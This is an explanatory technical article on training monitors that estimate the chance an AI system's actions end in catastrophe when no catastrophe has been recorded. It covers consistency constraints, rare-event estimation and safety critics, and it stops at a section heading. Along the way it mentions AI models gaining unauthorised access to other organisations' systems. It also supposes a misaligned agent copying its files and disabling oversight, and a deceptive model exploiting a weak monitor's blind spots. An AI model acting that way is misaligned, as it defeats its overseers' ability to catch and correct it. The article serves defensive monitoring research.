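# Training harm monitors by self-consistency when there are no examples of catastrophe

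## Training a monitor for harms that have never been recorded

A harm monitor is a model that estimates the probability that another AI system's behaviour will end in serious harm. Its input may be a chat transcript, a software agent's commands or a robot's camera feed. Developers use the estimate to decide whether to block an action, stop a run or call in a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitor already in use, which checks the company's internal traffic with probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations), a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, backed by human responders.

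OpenAI tests that system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is reasonable for harms that have happened or that someone can stage. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But there are no recorded cases to learn from for the worst harms, such as an AI system helping to kill a large number of people.

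The usual way of building a classifier fails when no catastrophe has ever been recorded. In supervised training, developers collect episodes, label each one 1 if it ended in the catastrophe of interest and 0 if it did not, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. If every label is 0, a monitor that answers "safe" to everything has zero training error.

On a record with no disasters, a monitor that always reports zero risk scores better than one that reports the true risk. Suppose an agent takes an action with a 5% chance of disaster and no disaster follows. A monitor that reported the true risk, 0.05, would have a squared error of 0.0025 on that episode, and the always-safe monitor would have none. In a long enough record, some of these actions would end in disaster, and the always-safe monitor's errors on those would outweigh its small advantage on the rest. When the disasters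 are catastrophes, nobody wants a record long enough to include them.

### What a clean record does show

A run of harmless episodes puts an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. If n independent episodes each have the same probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Any higher p would have made the clean record less than 5% likely, so 3/n serves as a 95% upper bound. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who report zero complications in series of more than 30 patients.

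Ten thousand harmless episodes put an upper bound of about 0.03% on the rate of catastrophe. If the system runs a million episodes a day, that bound still allows about 300 catastrophes daily. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million harmless episodes.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those sampled. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, reports zero false admissions among 20 tested components, which gives an exact upper limit of 13.9%, but it warns that this limit is not guaranteed to hold for classes of components outside the test. The count of failures must also be correct. Anthropic found three of its four incidents through an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

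A short record of a language model's behavior can mislead because the model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 63.9%. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a bound established on one set of prompts may be a poor guide to the risk on another.

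More fundamentally, the 3/n rule uses only the count, and a count of zero provides very little information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that outside knowledge is especially valuable here, and that a cautious-looking 95% bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. A harm monitor needs a source for that outside knowledge.

### Recognising a catastrophe without an example of one

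The training signal can come from a judge who would recognize a catastrophe on sight. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano formalized this idea in 2016 as the problem of "learning with catastrophes". In this model, a catastrophe is an event so bad that the designers will not accept it even once. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript and a reward. During training, the designers can show any transcript to an oracle that decides whether it is catastrophic. They can use invented transcripts, so they can start querying the oracle before the agent has done anything in the world. Once the agent is deployed, the oracle is unavailable because nobody has time to review every action first.

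With unlimited questions to the oracle, one could run the agent in every possible environment, add each transcript the oracle flags to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until no environment produces a flag. This procedure converges for any competent learner, but searching through the environments takes exponential time. Christiano proposed adversarial training as a practical substitute. A second model acts as the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe, and the agent proceeds to a real episode only after this adversary has failed in a fixed number of games. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and did not expect it to be enough on its own.

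The set-up assumes that some policy stays safe in every environment. If the oracle judges only outcomes, no policy meets this condition, because some environment will produce the terrible outcome whatever the agent does. The oracle therefore has to judge decisions too, roughly by whether the agent could have known that its action would lead to harm, which is much harder than recognizing a disaster after it happens.

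The same kind of judge appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the non-profit that Christiano founded. Its running example is an engineering assistant M that receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm. The quantity of interest is

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from a chosen distribution of inputs.

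If the probability of a catastrophic failure is low enough, billions of samples may not contain one, so the Center hopes to estimate the probability from the structure of the network instead. Suppose C flags an action only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active on one in a hundred inputs. Treating the features as independent gives an estimated probability of (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, without anyone having to find a catastrophic input.

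This method assumes that the detector C has a reasonable chance of catching whatever catastrophes M outputs, and that a useful M exists that almost never sets C off. The Alignment Research Center says it does not know how to build such a detector. Its default plan is to give a weaker, trusted model extra time and let it question the stronger one. Even a small chance of catching each catastrophic action might be enough to tell a deceptive system from a benign one. The method fails completely if the stronger model knows which catastrophic actions the weaker model has no chance of recognising.

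Experiments have mostly avoided this difficulty by choosing events that are easy to recognise. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) replaced catastrophe with the event that a small language model outputs one particular token (a word or piece of a word). They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each input distribution to measure the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, counting how often the token appears almost always gives an estimate of zero. Importance sampling, which draws inputs likely to produce the token and then gives them less weight to correct for the selection, did best, followed by extrapolating from the model's activations.

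Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers, using a trained classifier to judge harm, and matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and shift effort towards partial answers that look likely to reach the rare event.

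Being able to recognise a catastrophe is a weaker assumption than having examples of one. A biologist can tell that a set of instructions would produce a dangerous pathogen even if nobody has ever followed them. The assumption is still substantial, and it recurs in later proposals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), for instance, the designer specifies the harmful event in advance. A monitor must also do more than recognise harm, because it has to estimate the risk numerically while the episode is still running and its outcome is undecided.

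### Consistency as a substitute for labels

Researchers have turned to consistency constraints to derive midway estimates from recognised endings. A consistency constraint is a relation that several outputs of one estimator must satisfy, and anyone can check it without knowing the right answer. Developers can therefore train the estimator without labels by penalising it for each violation. The constraints fall into three families.

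Constraints over time rest on the Bellman recursion. Write u(s) for the probability that an episode now in state s will end in catastrophe. Before the episode has ended,

u(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · u(s′),

where P(s → s′) is the chance that s′ is the next state. The risk now is the average of the risk one step later. At the end states the values are known: 1 for a catastrophe, 0 for a safe finish. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, call the property "temporal local consistency" and mention a self-driving car as an example, with the crash as the rare event.

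Suppose that, for such a car, tailgating leads to a near miss 10% of the time and to a safe arrival otherwise, and that a near miss leads to a crash 5% of the time. Then u(near miss) = 0.05 and u(tailgating) = 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. The log need not contain a drive that went all the way from tailgating to a crash, because the recursion combines the probabilities of the two steps.

Logical constraints link the answers to different questions. The simplest is

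p(A) + p(not A) = 1.

A monitor that assigns 30% to "this command will destroy the backups" and 40% to "this command will not destroy the backups" has made a mistake, and a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from it. The two probabilities must add up to 100%. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) turned this rule into a training loss in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by squaring the difference between p(A) and 1 − p(not A).

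The remaining family covers wording. If x′ is a paraphrase of x, then

p(x) = p(x′).

Deployed monitors easily break this rule. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) describe a guard model, which rates the safety of chatbot replies. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and another polite refusal a score of 0.41, low enough to count as unsafe.

### Trivial solutions, anchors and identification

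Each of these constraints has solutions that are perfectly consistent and worthless:

- Always answering 50% passes every negation check (0.5 + 0.5 = 1) and every paraphrase check.
- Always answering 0 passes the recursion when no failure is on record, since the average of zeros is zero.

Outputs like these are trivial solutions, which satisfy the constraint but carry no information about the case. Training can lead a model towards them. Pinneri and Louizos found that one way of training a guard model to score paraphrases consistently pushed its scores towards "safe" in general, which made it "robust in a trivial sense" but less accurate.

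Combining the families does not remove the problem. A monitor could give "this will end in catastrophe" probability 0 and "this will not end in catastrophe" probability 1, in every state and under every wording. It would pass the negation rule, the paraphrase rule and the recursion, and it would fit a harmless record exactly, so consistency checks alone cannot rule it out.

Only outside information can do that. An anchor is outside information that fixes some of the estimator's values, such as states known to be safe or states that a judge recognises as failures. If the car's log contains near misses but no crash, the recursion sets both u(near miss) and u(tailgating) to 0. An engineer who knows from braking tests that one near miss in twenty ends in a crash can fix u(near miss) at 0.05. The recursion then again gives 0.005 for tailgating, with no crash on record. It applies the engineer's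 knowledge to an earlier state, but it could not have derived the 0.05 from the log.

An estimation problem is identified when the constraints and data together leave only one possible answer. The negation rule alone falls far short of this. Burns and colleagues rule out the 50% answer with a penalty for unconfident outputs, but a probe with every answer right and one with every answer reversed still get the same loss, so something else has to determine which side means "true".

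For harm monitors, identification may be more dangerous when it succeeds than when it fails. If safe arrivals are anchored at 0 and every recorded path ends in a safe arrival, the recursion has exactly one solution (one fixed point, in mathematical terms), which is 0 everywhere. That solution describes the record correctly, but it is wrong if crashes are possible.

### Scoring a monitor

Tests of harm monitors often use two measures. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

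Suppose a monitor scores two harmful episodes 0.9 and 0.3, and three harmless ones 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The squared gaps between these scores and the true labels (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) are 0.01, 0.49, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, which average to a Brier score of 0.16. The monitor ranks five of the six pairs of harmful and harmless episodes correctly (it wrongly ranks the harmless 0.5 above the harmful 0.3), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

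Neither the Brier score nor AUROC is much use for very rare harms. If one episode in 10,000 is catastrophic, a monitor that always answers 0 gets a Brier score of 0.0001, which looks very good. Its AUROC, with ties counted as half, is 0.5, which is no better than chance. But if the record contains no catastrophes, AUROC is undefined because there is no harmful case to rank, and the always-0 monitor gets a perfect Brier score of 0.

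Squared error also barely penalizes mistakes about tiny probabilities. If the true risk is 10^−5 and the estimate is 10^−7, the estimate is a hundred times too low, but the squared error is only about 10^−10. Wu and Hilton therefore scored their methods with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. This loss is about 94 for that estimate and about 3.6 for one that is a hundred times too high. It is undefined when the estimate is exactly 0, which is the most common failure in this field, and their workaround requires the true probabilities.

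Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, offer a replacement that stays finite at zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize an underestimate than an overestimate. This setting can change which method wins. A method that tended to guess high could beat a less biased one when the penalty for underestimates was very high, but when the penalties were roughly equal, the less biased method won on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other.

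## Estimating the chance of a rare event from short records

The best evidence that a consistency constraint can make up for missing examples comes from the statistics of rare events. Cheng and Weare proved that an estimator built on the Bellman recursion can give accurate probabilities for a rare event from records much shorter than the typical wait for that event. On some of the same problems, counting outcomes takes exponentially more data. The proof makes three assumptions about the system and the data, and an ordinary log of an AI system's behaviour is likely to violate two of them.

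### The committor

Chemists call this quantity the committor. It is the probability that a system starting in a given state reaches one set of states before another. *Predicting rare events using neural networks and short-trajectory data* (Strahan, Finkel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a moderate storm, whose committor is the chance that it grows into an intense hurricane before it dies down. *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories for Rare Event Dynamics* (Banushkina and Krivov, 2025) mentions uses outside the physical sciences, such as a patient's chance of recovery and a player's chance of winning from a given chess position.

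The harm probability u(s) is a committor too, with catastrophes as the first set of states and safe finishes as the second.

### Two ways to estimate it

The Monte Carlo estimate of u(i) is the fraction of episodes started in state i that end in catastrophe. For small u, its relative error with M episodes is about √(1/(M·u)) (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, *Approximating committor functions*, 2026), so estimating a one-in-a-million risk to within about 10% takes about 100 million episodes. Each episode must also run to its end, whereas temporal-difference (TD) learning has a target to train on after each step. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the main contrast between the two methods.

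Cheng and Weare studied a simple form of TD called least-squares TD, or LSTD. It works on a system with a finite list of states, as follows:

1. Collect many short runs. Each starts in some undecided state and lasts a fixed number of steps, called the lag time, which can be as short as one step. A run that reaches an end state early stops there.
2. For each pair of states i and j, compute the fraction of runs from i that were in j when the lag time ran out. Call this fraction S(i, j).
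3. Set u to 1 at the catastrophe and 0 at the safe finish.
4. Solve the equations u(i) = Σ S(i, j) · u(j) for all the undecided states at once.

No run has to reach an ending. With an unlimited lag time, every run does reach one, and LSTD becomes the Monte Carlo estimate. If no run starts in state i, neither method gives a value for u(i).

### A five-state example

Take a system with states 0 to 4, where 0 is a safe finish and 4 is a catastrophe. From states 1, 2 and 3, each step goes up with probability 0.1 and down with probability 0.9. The recursion gives three equations:

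u(1) = 0.1 · u(2)

u(2) = 0.1 · u(3) + 0.9 · u(1)

u(3) = 0.1 + 0.9 · u(2)

Their solution is u(1) = 0.00122, u(2) = 0.0122 and u(3) = 0.111.

Only about one in 820 episodes that start in state 1 ends in catastrophe, and Monte Carlo relies on counting those episodes. LSTD needs only the frequencies of the local steps, each of which is at least one in ten. With 1,000 observed steps from each of the three middle states, its estimate of u(1) would typically be off by about 18%. Monte Carlo needs about 27,000 episodes from state 1 to be as accurate, which is about 33,000 steps compared with 3,000 for LSTD. The gap widens quickly as the ladder gets longer.

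Suppose that the data contain no step from 3 to 4, so every recorded step from state 3 goes down to 2. The last equation becomes u(3) = u(2), and the only solution is 0 in every state, as it was for the car with no recorded crash. Any number of recorded steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 would leave this solution unchanged.

The developer can put in a guess for the missing step. If ε is the guessed probability of going from 3 to 4, the equations give

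u(1) = ε / (81 + 10ε).

The true value, ε = 0.1, again gives an estimated risk of 0.00122. A guess of 0.01, which is ten times too low, gives about 0.00012, which is 9.9 times too low. The estimated risk is therefore almost proportional to the guess.

The guess does not affect the states' relative risks. For any ε above zero, state 2 is exactly 10 times as risky as state 1, and state 3 is 91 times as risky. A monitor built this way would rank episodes correctly even if its probabilities were off by a factor of a thousand. That is enough to decide which episodes a human reviewer should see first, but a rule such as "stop the run if the risk exceeds one in 10,000" requires accurate probabilities.

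Even the ranking depends on the catastrophe having only one route into it. If a second route led through another state with its own unseen last step, comparing the two routes would depend on a guess about each last step, and the recursion could not correct either guess.

### Why the standard theory predicted no advantage

LSTD solves a system of linear equations whose coefficients come from data. According to the classical theory of such systems, small errors in the coefficients can grow in the solution by up to a factor called the condition number. Cheng and Weare show that one part of this factor is at least as large as the average wait for an ending divided by the lag time, and in many rare-event problems the rest of the factor does not offset it. If errors grew that much, LSTD would need so many short runs that they would save little over waiting for the event itself.

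They describe this analysis as "wildly pessimistic". The worst case allows a large error on a tiny probability, but when an analyst estimates a step's probability by its observed frequency, the variance of the estimate is at most proportional to that probability. Very unlikely steps therefore get very small errors.

Their first theorem makes use of this. Let M be the number of short runs, and let μ(k) be the share of them that start in state k. For large M, the squared relative error of the estimate for state i is about σ²/(M · u(i)²), where

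σ² / u(i)² ≤ Σ S(k, l) / (μ(k) · Q(k, l)²).

The sum runs over every undecided state k and every other state l. Q(k, l) is the chance that the system, starting in k, reaches l before it returns to k or ends somewhere else. A pair of states adds a lot to the error when the probability of a jump between them is large compared with the square of Q, or when few runs start in k. Neither the average wait for the event nor the size of u(i) appears in the bound.

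In the five-state example, with equal numbers of runs from states 1, 2 and 3, the bound is 100 and the actual value for state 1 is about 92. For Monte Carlo, with a third of its episodes starting in state 1, the value is about 2,460.

### The three assumptions

The second theorem covers what happens as the number of states n grows. It assumes the following:

- **Enough starts everywhere.** Every undecided state gets at least a fixed fraction of an equal share of the runs. In symbols, μ(i) ≥ α/n for some constant α above zero.
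- **A chain of likely steps.** Draw an arrow from i to j whenever S(i, j) is at least some constant c. Following the arrows, one can get from any undecided state to any other state, including the end states. The constant c must not shrink as n grows.
- **Few long jumps.** Let d be the smallest number of arrows between i and j. The probability of jumping directly from i to j falls off at least as fast as exp(−β · d²), up to a constant factor, for some β above zero.

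Under these assumptions, σ²/u(i)² for a committor grows no faster than n³. The number of short runs needed for a given relative accuracy therefore grows no faster than n³. This holds even in systems where the risk shrinks exponentially with n and Monte Carlo needs exponentially many episodes.

The assumption about likely steps limits which rare events the method can handle. LSTD does well on an event that has a probability of one in a million because it requires six successive steps of probability 0.1. A few hundred observations of each step already give a rough estimate. If the event instead requires a single step of probability one in a million, the system must be observed leaving the preceding state about a million times to see that step once, so the recursion doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

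It is hard to say which kind of event an AI catastrophe would be. A long operation in which a misaligned agent gains access, copies its files and then disables oversight looks like a series of steps that each happen fairly often in tests, while a single reply with workable instructions for a weapon looks more like one very unlikely step.

The arrows must also lead into the catastrophe, so the theorem assumes that the developers can sample some state from which the catastrophe follows within one lag time with probability at least c. Given enough runs, the data will contain catastrophes. A run may record only the last step of a catastrophe, separately from the events that would lead up to it, but the theorem does not cover data that contain no catastrophes.

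The analysis also applies only to a finite table of states, and Cheng and Weare leave continuous systems to future work. They did not analyse the more common online form of TD, which adjusts the estimate after each observation, but they expect it to converge very slowly when the event is rare.

### Experiments with 20, 40 and 80 states

Cheng and Weare tested the method on a line of n states in which each step moves to a neighbour or stays put. The system spends most of its time near the two ends and the middle. Crossing between these regions gets exponentially harder as n grows, though every move to a neighbour still has a probability of at least 0.13. The task was to estimate the chance of reaching the far end before the near one.

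From the state next to the near end, the exact formula gives a success probability of about 0.008 for n = 20, 0.0002 for n = 40 and 0.0000003 for n = 80. For n = 80, Monte Carlo would need about 3.6 million complete episodes from that state to produce one success on average.

LSTD received 10n³ one-step runs, spread evenly over the undecided states, and the experiment was repeated 30,000 times. LSTD's squared relative error grew more slowly than n³, while Monte Carlo's error grew exponentially. A similar test on the average time until the system reaches either end gave the same pattern.

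The error also depends on the lag time. In a version of the 40-state system where moves were five times less likely, the system did not move in most one-step runs. The error was lowest with a lag of about 30 steps, which was long enough for the system to move but far shorter than a full episode.

These results did not hold when Cheng and Weare repeated the experiment with starting states drawn at their natural frequency, meaning the share of time the system spends in each state when left to itself. The error of LSTD then also grew exponentially with n. At n = 80 the equations usually had no unique solution, so the method gave no estimate.

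At n = 80, spreading the roughly 5.1 million runs evenly gives each undecided state more than 65,000. If the runs were instead distributed by how often the system naturally visits each state, the least visited states would get fewer than two each on average. These states lie in the two gaps between the regions where the system spends most of its time, and the system has to cross both to get from one end to the other.

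### Why deployment logs resemble the failing case

A deployment log records states as often as they occur, so most of its data comes from states where the risk of disaster is close to zero. A coding agent, for example, spends nearly all of its steps reading files, editing them and running tests. States that come shortly before a disaster, such as one in which the agent holds stolen credentials and has started to use them, appear rarely or never.

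If every episode in a log starts in state 1 and runs to its end, fitting LSTD with a one-step lag to all the recorded steps gives exactly the Monte Carlo estimate of u(1), which is the fraction of episodes that ended in catastrophe. This is because the step frequencies, applied from state 1, reproduce the number of times each step appears in the log, including the steps into the catastrophe. In the five-state example, 820 episodes from state 1 pass through state 3 about ten times in total, and about one of those visits leads to state 4.

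When episodes start in various states, the average of the LSTD estimates for those states, weighted by how often episodes start in each, still equals the overall share of catastrophes in the log. The recursion can divide that share among situations better than counting can, because it pools data from episodes that start differently but pass through the same state. However, it cannot improve the estimate of the overall share. If the log contains no catastrophes, that estimate is zero, and the log supports no tighter bound on the overall rate than the 3/n rule gives.

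The large savings in the experiments came from deliberately placing the system in rare states and watching what it did next. Developers can do some of this with software agents by restoring a saved session from the middle of a suspicious run and letting the agent continue many times in a sandbox. That would supply frequencies for the lower rungs of the ladder. The last rung is often a change in the outside world that a sandbox can't replay, such as a person acting on the agent's instructions. Developers still need an outside estimate for that step, and an error in it carries through to the final estimate, as the guess did above.

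### Neural networks in place of the table

Real systems have too many states for a table, so Strahan and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the committor. Their training loss penalises the gap between the network's output at the start of a short run and its average output at the end of such runs. It also penalises any departure from 0 or 1 at the end states.

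The loss needs two independent runs from every starting point. Training aims to make the *average* gap small, but squaring the gap from a single run would also penalise the network for randomness in where the run ended. Multiplying the gaps from two runs removes this bias. A log normally contains only one continuation of each situation, and the researchers name the need for two runs as an obstacle to using recorded data.

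They first tested the network on a small physical model with a known answer, in which a particle moves between valleys. When the starting points clustered in the valleys, where the particle naturally spends its time, the network could not find a good solution at any lag time. Accuracy improved greatly as the starting points became more evenly spread. The same happened with the table, so the network's ability to generalise did not make up for missing data between the valleys.

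They addressed this by adding data during training. They divided the space of states into bins, measured how badly the network violated the recursion in each bin, and started new runs where the violation was largest. This moved the sampling into the transition region without anyone having to specify its location. The method worked only for barriers of less than about ten times the typical energy of the random motion.

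The largest test used a 75-variable model of the polar vortex, the ring of strong winter winds high above the Arctic. In the model, a strong vortex takes more than 1,000 days on average to collapse. The network learned the probability of collapse from ten-day runs, and its predictions agreed well with a 500,000-day reference simulation.

This impressive result does not show learning without examples, because the researchers drew their initial starting points from a 50,000-day simulation, long enough that one would expect it to include collapses. The final data set had 270,000 pairs of ten-day runs, or up to 5.4 million simulated days, more than ten times the length of the reference simulation. The method allowed short runs that could go in parallel, but it did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

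### Sampling the rare region

Since then, much of the research on committors has focused on getting data from the region between the end states. *Iterative Neural Variational Solver of Committor Function in Under-damped Langevin Dynamics* (2026) still describes this as a major challenge. It lists two common remedies, sampling more where the estimated committor changes quickly and sampling more where the current estimate doesn't satisfy the committor's equation. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) traces neural-network estimates of the committor back to 2019 and describes several later attempts to ease the sampling problem.

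In *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to propose new training points where the committor changes fastest. For complex molecules, this can produce physically impossible arrangements of atoms, so they generated points in a compressed description of the molecule that another network had learned from real arrangements. A developer who used a language model to write near-catastrophe transcripts would face a similar problem, since a monitor trained on implausible transcripts may learn little about real ones.

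The approach of Pigeon and colleagues comes closest to starting without examples. At the outset it needs only definitions of the two end states and a simulator. It trains a rough committor on data from near the end states, then uses this to guide a method called adaptive multilevel splitting:

1. Start a batch of runs from the safe side and let each continue until it returns there or reaches the target.
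2. Score each run by the highest committor estimate it reached on the way.
3. Discard the runs with the lowest scores and replace them with new ones that branch off from the survivors.
4. Repeat until every run in the batch reaches the target.

The researchers weight the runs to correct for the selection, then retrain the committor on all of them and repeat the process until the estimate stops changing. *Ceci n'est pas un committor, yet it samples like one* (2026) also uses an approximate committor to steer the simulation along the whole path between the end states.

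The splitting method can find a rare event that nobody has recorded, which the recursion cannot do by itself. It needs a simulator that can produce the last step and a definition of the target that a computer can check. Pigeon and colleagues tested it only on two-dimensional problems. They also warn that, with some training losses, a network can satisfy the equation by giving the same answer everywhere if the training points do not cover the edges of the end states well enough.

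Because the events are rare, estimates of their probability are hard both to make and to check. Banushkina and Krivov note that the true committor is generally unknown for realistic systems, and that most batches of training data contain few or no rare events, so the network learns little from them. A low average error can also be misleading. Suppose transition states are a thousand times rarer than ordinary ones, and a method labels all of them correctly but also mistakes 1% of ordinary states for transition states. Ten of every eleven states it labels as transitions will then be ordinary ones.

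They distinguish between estimating the committor accurately within the region the data cover and learning one that holds in unseen states. Their method does the first, and they test it by checking that the estimate satisfies its equation at every level of risk and over many lengths of time. One test used a long simulation of a folding protein, and the data contained 146 transitions. They say that learning a committor for the whole space would take exponentially more data and is usually infeasible. A monitor for unprecedented harms would need an estimate that holds in unseen states.

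### Rare outputs of language models

Liu and colleagues applied a splitting method to text from language models. The state is the partial answer, and the committor is the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. Their method keeps a fixed number of partial answers, each carrying a share of the total probability. At set points it sorts them into groups by some measure of progress towards harm and gives each group about the same number of continuations, so even a group with a tiny share of the probability gets many attempts. The final estimate is the total share of the harmful answers, and it is correct on average whatever measure the researchers use for sorting.

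The measure does affect how many samples the method needs. One test used a small story-writing model and a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Sorting partial stories by the model's internal activations early on and by a toxicity score later was, at best, about 2.2 times as efficient as Monte Carlo. Sorting by the toxicity score throughout was only 0.38 times as efficient as Monte Carlo, because the opening words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. Sorting at random was 0.18 times as efficient.

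A factor of two is far smaller than the exponential saving in the theorem. One likely reason is that partial answers of any real length almost never repeat, so separate runs seldom pass through the same state and there is little data to pool. Parulekar and Liu, who apply multilevel splitting to a model's activations, also note that finding one failure is different from estimating how probable failures are.

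Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the definition of harm changes after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold so that more stories counted as harmful, then re-estimated the probability from the old samples. Two importance-sampling methods, whose samples were targeted at the original definition, gave estimates about 60% too low. The splitting method's estimates were off by only 1% to 14%, because all its text came from the original model and still included stories that counted as harmless under the old definition.

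## Safety critics that learn from a self-consistency equation

Robotics uses a version of the Bellman recursion that gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. A safety critic is a function that takes a state and a proposed action and outputs whether the action makes failure unavoidable. A car travelling at 100 miles an hour one metre from a wall can no longer avoid the crash by braking or steering, so a correct critic marks every action in that state as unsafe. A controller can use the critic to reject an unsafe action while it still has a safe alternative.

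The harm probability u(s) is an average over what the system is likely to do next, whereas the critic's value is computed on the assumption that the controller will choose as well as possible from the next step on. Developers who applied such a critic to an AI agent would learn the last moment at which they could still prevent a disaster, but not how likely the agent is to cause one if they do nothing.

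### An equation with several solutions

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, studied a critic b(s, a) that takes only the values 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). They assume a finite list of actions and a deterministic system, in which an action in a given state always has the same result. Let i(s) be 1 if s is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The correct critic satisfies

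b(s, a) = i(s) + (1 − i(s)) · min b(s′, a′),

where s′ is the state that follows and the minimum runs over the actions a′ available there. With only zeros and ones, this is a logical OR: an action is unsafe if the system has already failed, or if every action in the next state is unsafe.

The equation can have more than one solution. Suppose a parked car can either stay parked or drive into a wall. Driving has the value 1, because it leads to a failure state. For staying parked, the equation becomes

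b(parked, stay) = min{b(parked, stay), 1},

which holds whether b(parked, stay) is 0 or 1. Staying parked is safe if staying parked is safe, and unsafe if staying parked is unsafe. The five-state example in the previous section avoided this circularity because every episode eventually reached an end state with a known value. A system that stays safe forever never reaches one.

The equation does not define a contraction. A contraction is an update rule that brings any two candidate solutions closer together by at least a fixed factor each time. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting point. The usual convergence proofs for temporal-difference learning rely on the update being a contraction.

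### What the solutions have in common

Castellano and colleagues proved that every solution except "everything is unsafe" describes a region in which the system can stay safe forever. Let C be the set of states with at least one action marked 0, and suppose the system takes such an action from a state in C. The right-hand side of the equation can be 0 only if the current state is not a failure and the next state also has an action marked 0. The next state is therefore also in C, so the system can keep taking actions marked 0 and never reach a failure.

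They also proved that the system cannot enter C from outside. If a non-failure state had an action leading into C, the equation would give that action the value 0, so the state would itself belong to C. A solution can still leave out a separate safe region. For example, if a car could be in either of two car parks with no road between them, one solution would mark both as safe and others would mark only one. Solutions may therefore mark a safe state as unsafe, but they never mark an unsafe state as safe.

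That guarantee covers only the failures that i(s) marks. If i(s) is 0 throughout the data, the equation reduces to

b(s, a) = min b(s′, a′).

When no failures are marked, setting every value to 0 satisfies the self-consistency equation, and so does setting every value to 1. "Everything is safe" and "everything is unsafe" both fit the data perfectly, and more data without failures can't distinguish them. The theorem remains true, but the whole state space counts as a region that avoids failures.

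Adding states known to be safe doesn't solve this problem. It rules out a critic that marks every state unsafe, but a critic that marks every state safe still fits perfectly. It also forces the critic to mark as safe every recorded state from which the system later returned to a known-safe one. If an agent did something dangerous without consequence and then went back to routine work, the critic would have to mark the dangerous states as safe.

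Even with failures on record, the binary critic is poorly suited to systems with a lot of randomness, because its rule marks an action as unsafe if it carries any chance of unavoidable failure. For a language-model agent, that could be almost every action.

### Training until the labels reproduce themselves

Castellano and colleagues turned the equation into a training procedure for a neural network:

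1. Train the network on a set of state–action pairs known to be safe, all labelled 0. These might come from states near a stable balance point, or from runs of a controller that engineers already trust.
2. Run episodes, choosing at random among the actions that the network currently marks as safe. Store every step, along with whether the state was a failure.
3. Compute a label for each stored step from the right-hand side of the equation, using the network's own output for the next state. Put the steps with labels of at least 0.5 into an "unsafe" set.
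4. Retrain the network on the known-safe pairs and the unsafe set until it classifies all of them correctly.
5. Compute the labels again, since the network has changed. If it now gets any of them wrong, retrain it. Once the labels reproduce themselves, collect more episodes.

Information about danger enters at step 3, where a failure state gets the label 1 whatever the network outputs. Later rounds spread that label to earlier states from which the system could no longer avoid failure. The researchers found that including the known-safe pairs helped keep the network from marking everything as unsafe.

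Without any failures, the procedure would probably stop at once. A network trained only on examples labelled 0 is likely to output values near 0 everywhere, so the unsafe set would be empty and the network would pass the consistency check on the first attempt.

The researchers tested the procedure on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep from falling past the horizontal. The state was the rod's angle and its speed of rotation, and the motor could apply five levels of torque. The known-safe set was a small grid of points around the upright position. Training alternated between collecting 10 episodes of up to 200 steps each and updating the network.

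The researchers compared their binary critic with an established one that receives the distance to failure at every step and uses a discount factor of 0.9999. Over five runs, the binary critic led to far fewer falls during training. After training, a controller choosing at random among the actions the binary critic marked as safe avoided falling in almost every test. The discounted critic matched this only when the researchers made it also reject actions with small positive safety values, which left the controller with fewer actions to choose from.

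The researchers call these results preliminary, and a system with two state variables is a very small test. The binary critic also learned from falls, which are harmless in a simulator, although it needed fewer of them. The experiment therefore does not show that the method can learn about a failure it has never seen.

### What a discount factor changes

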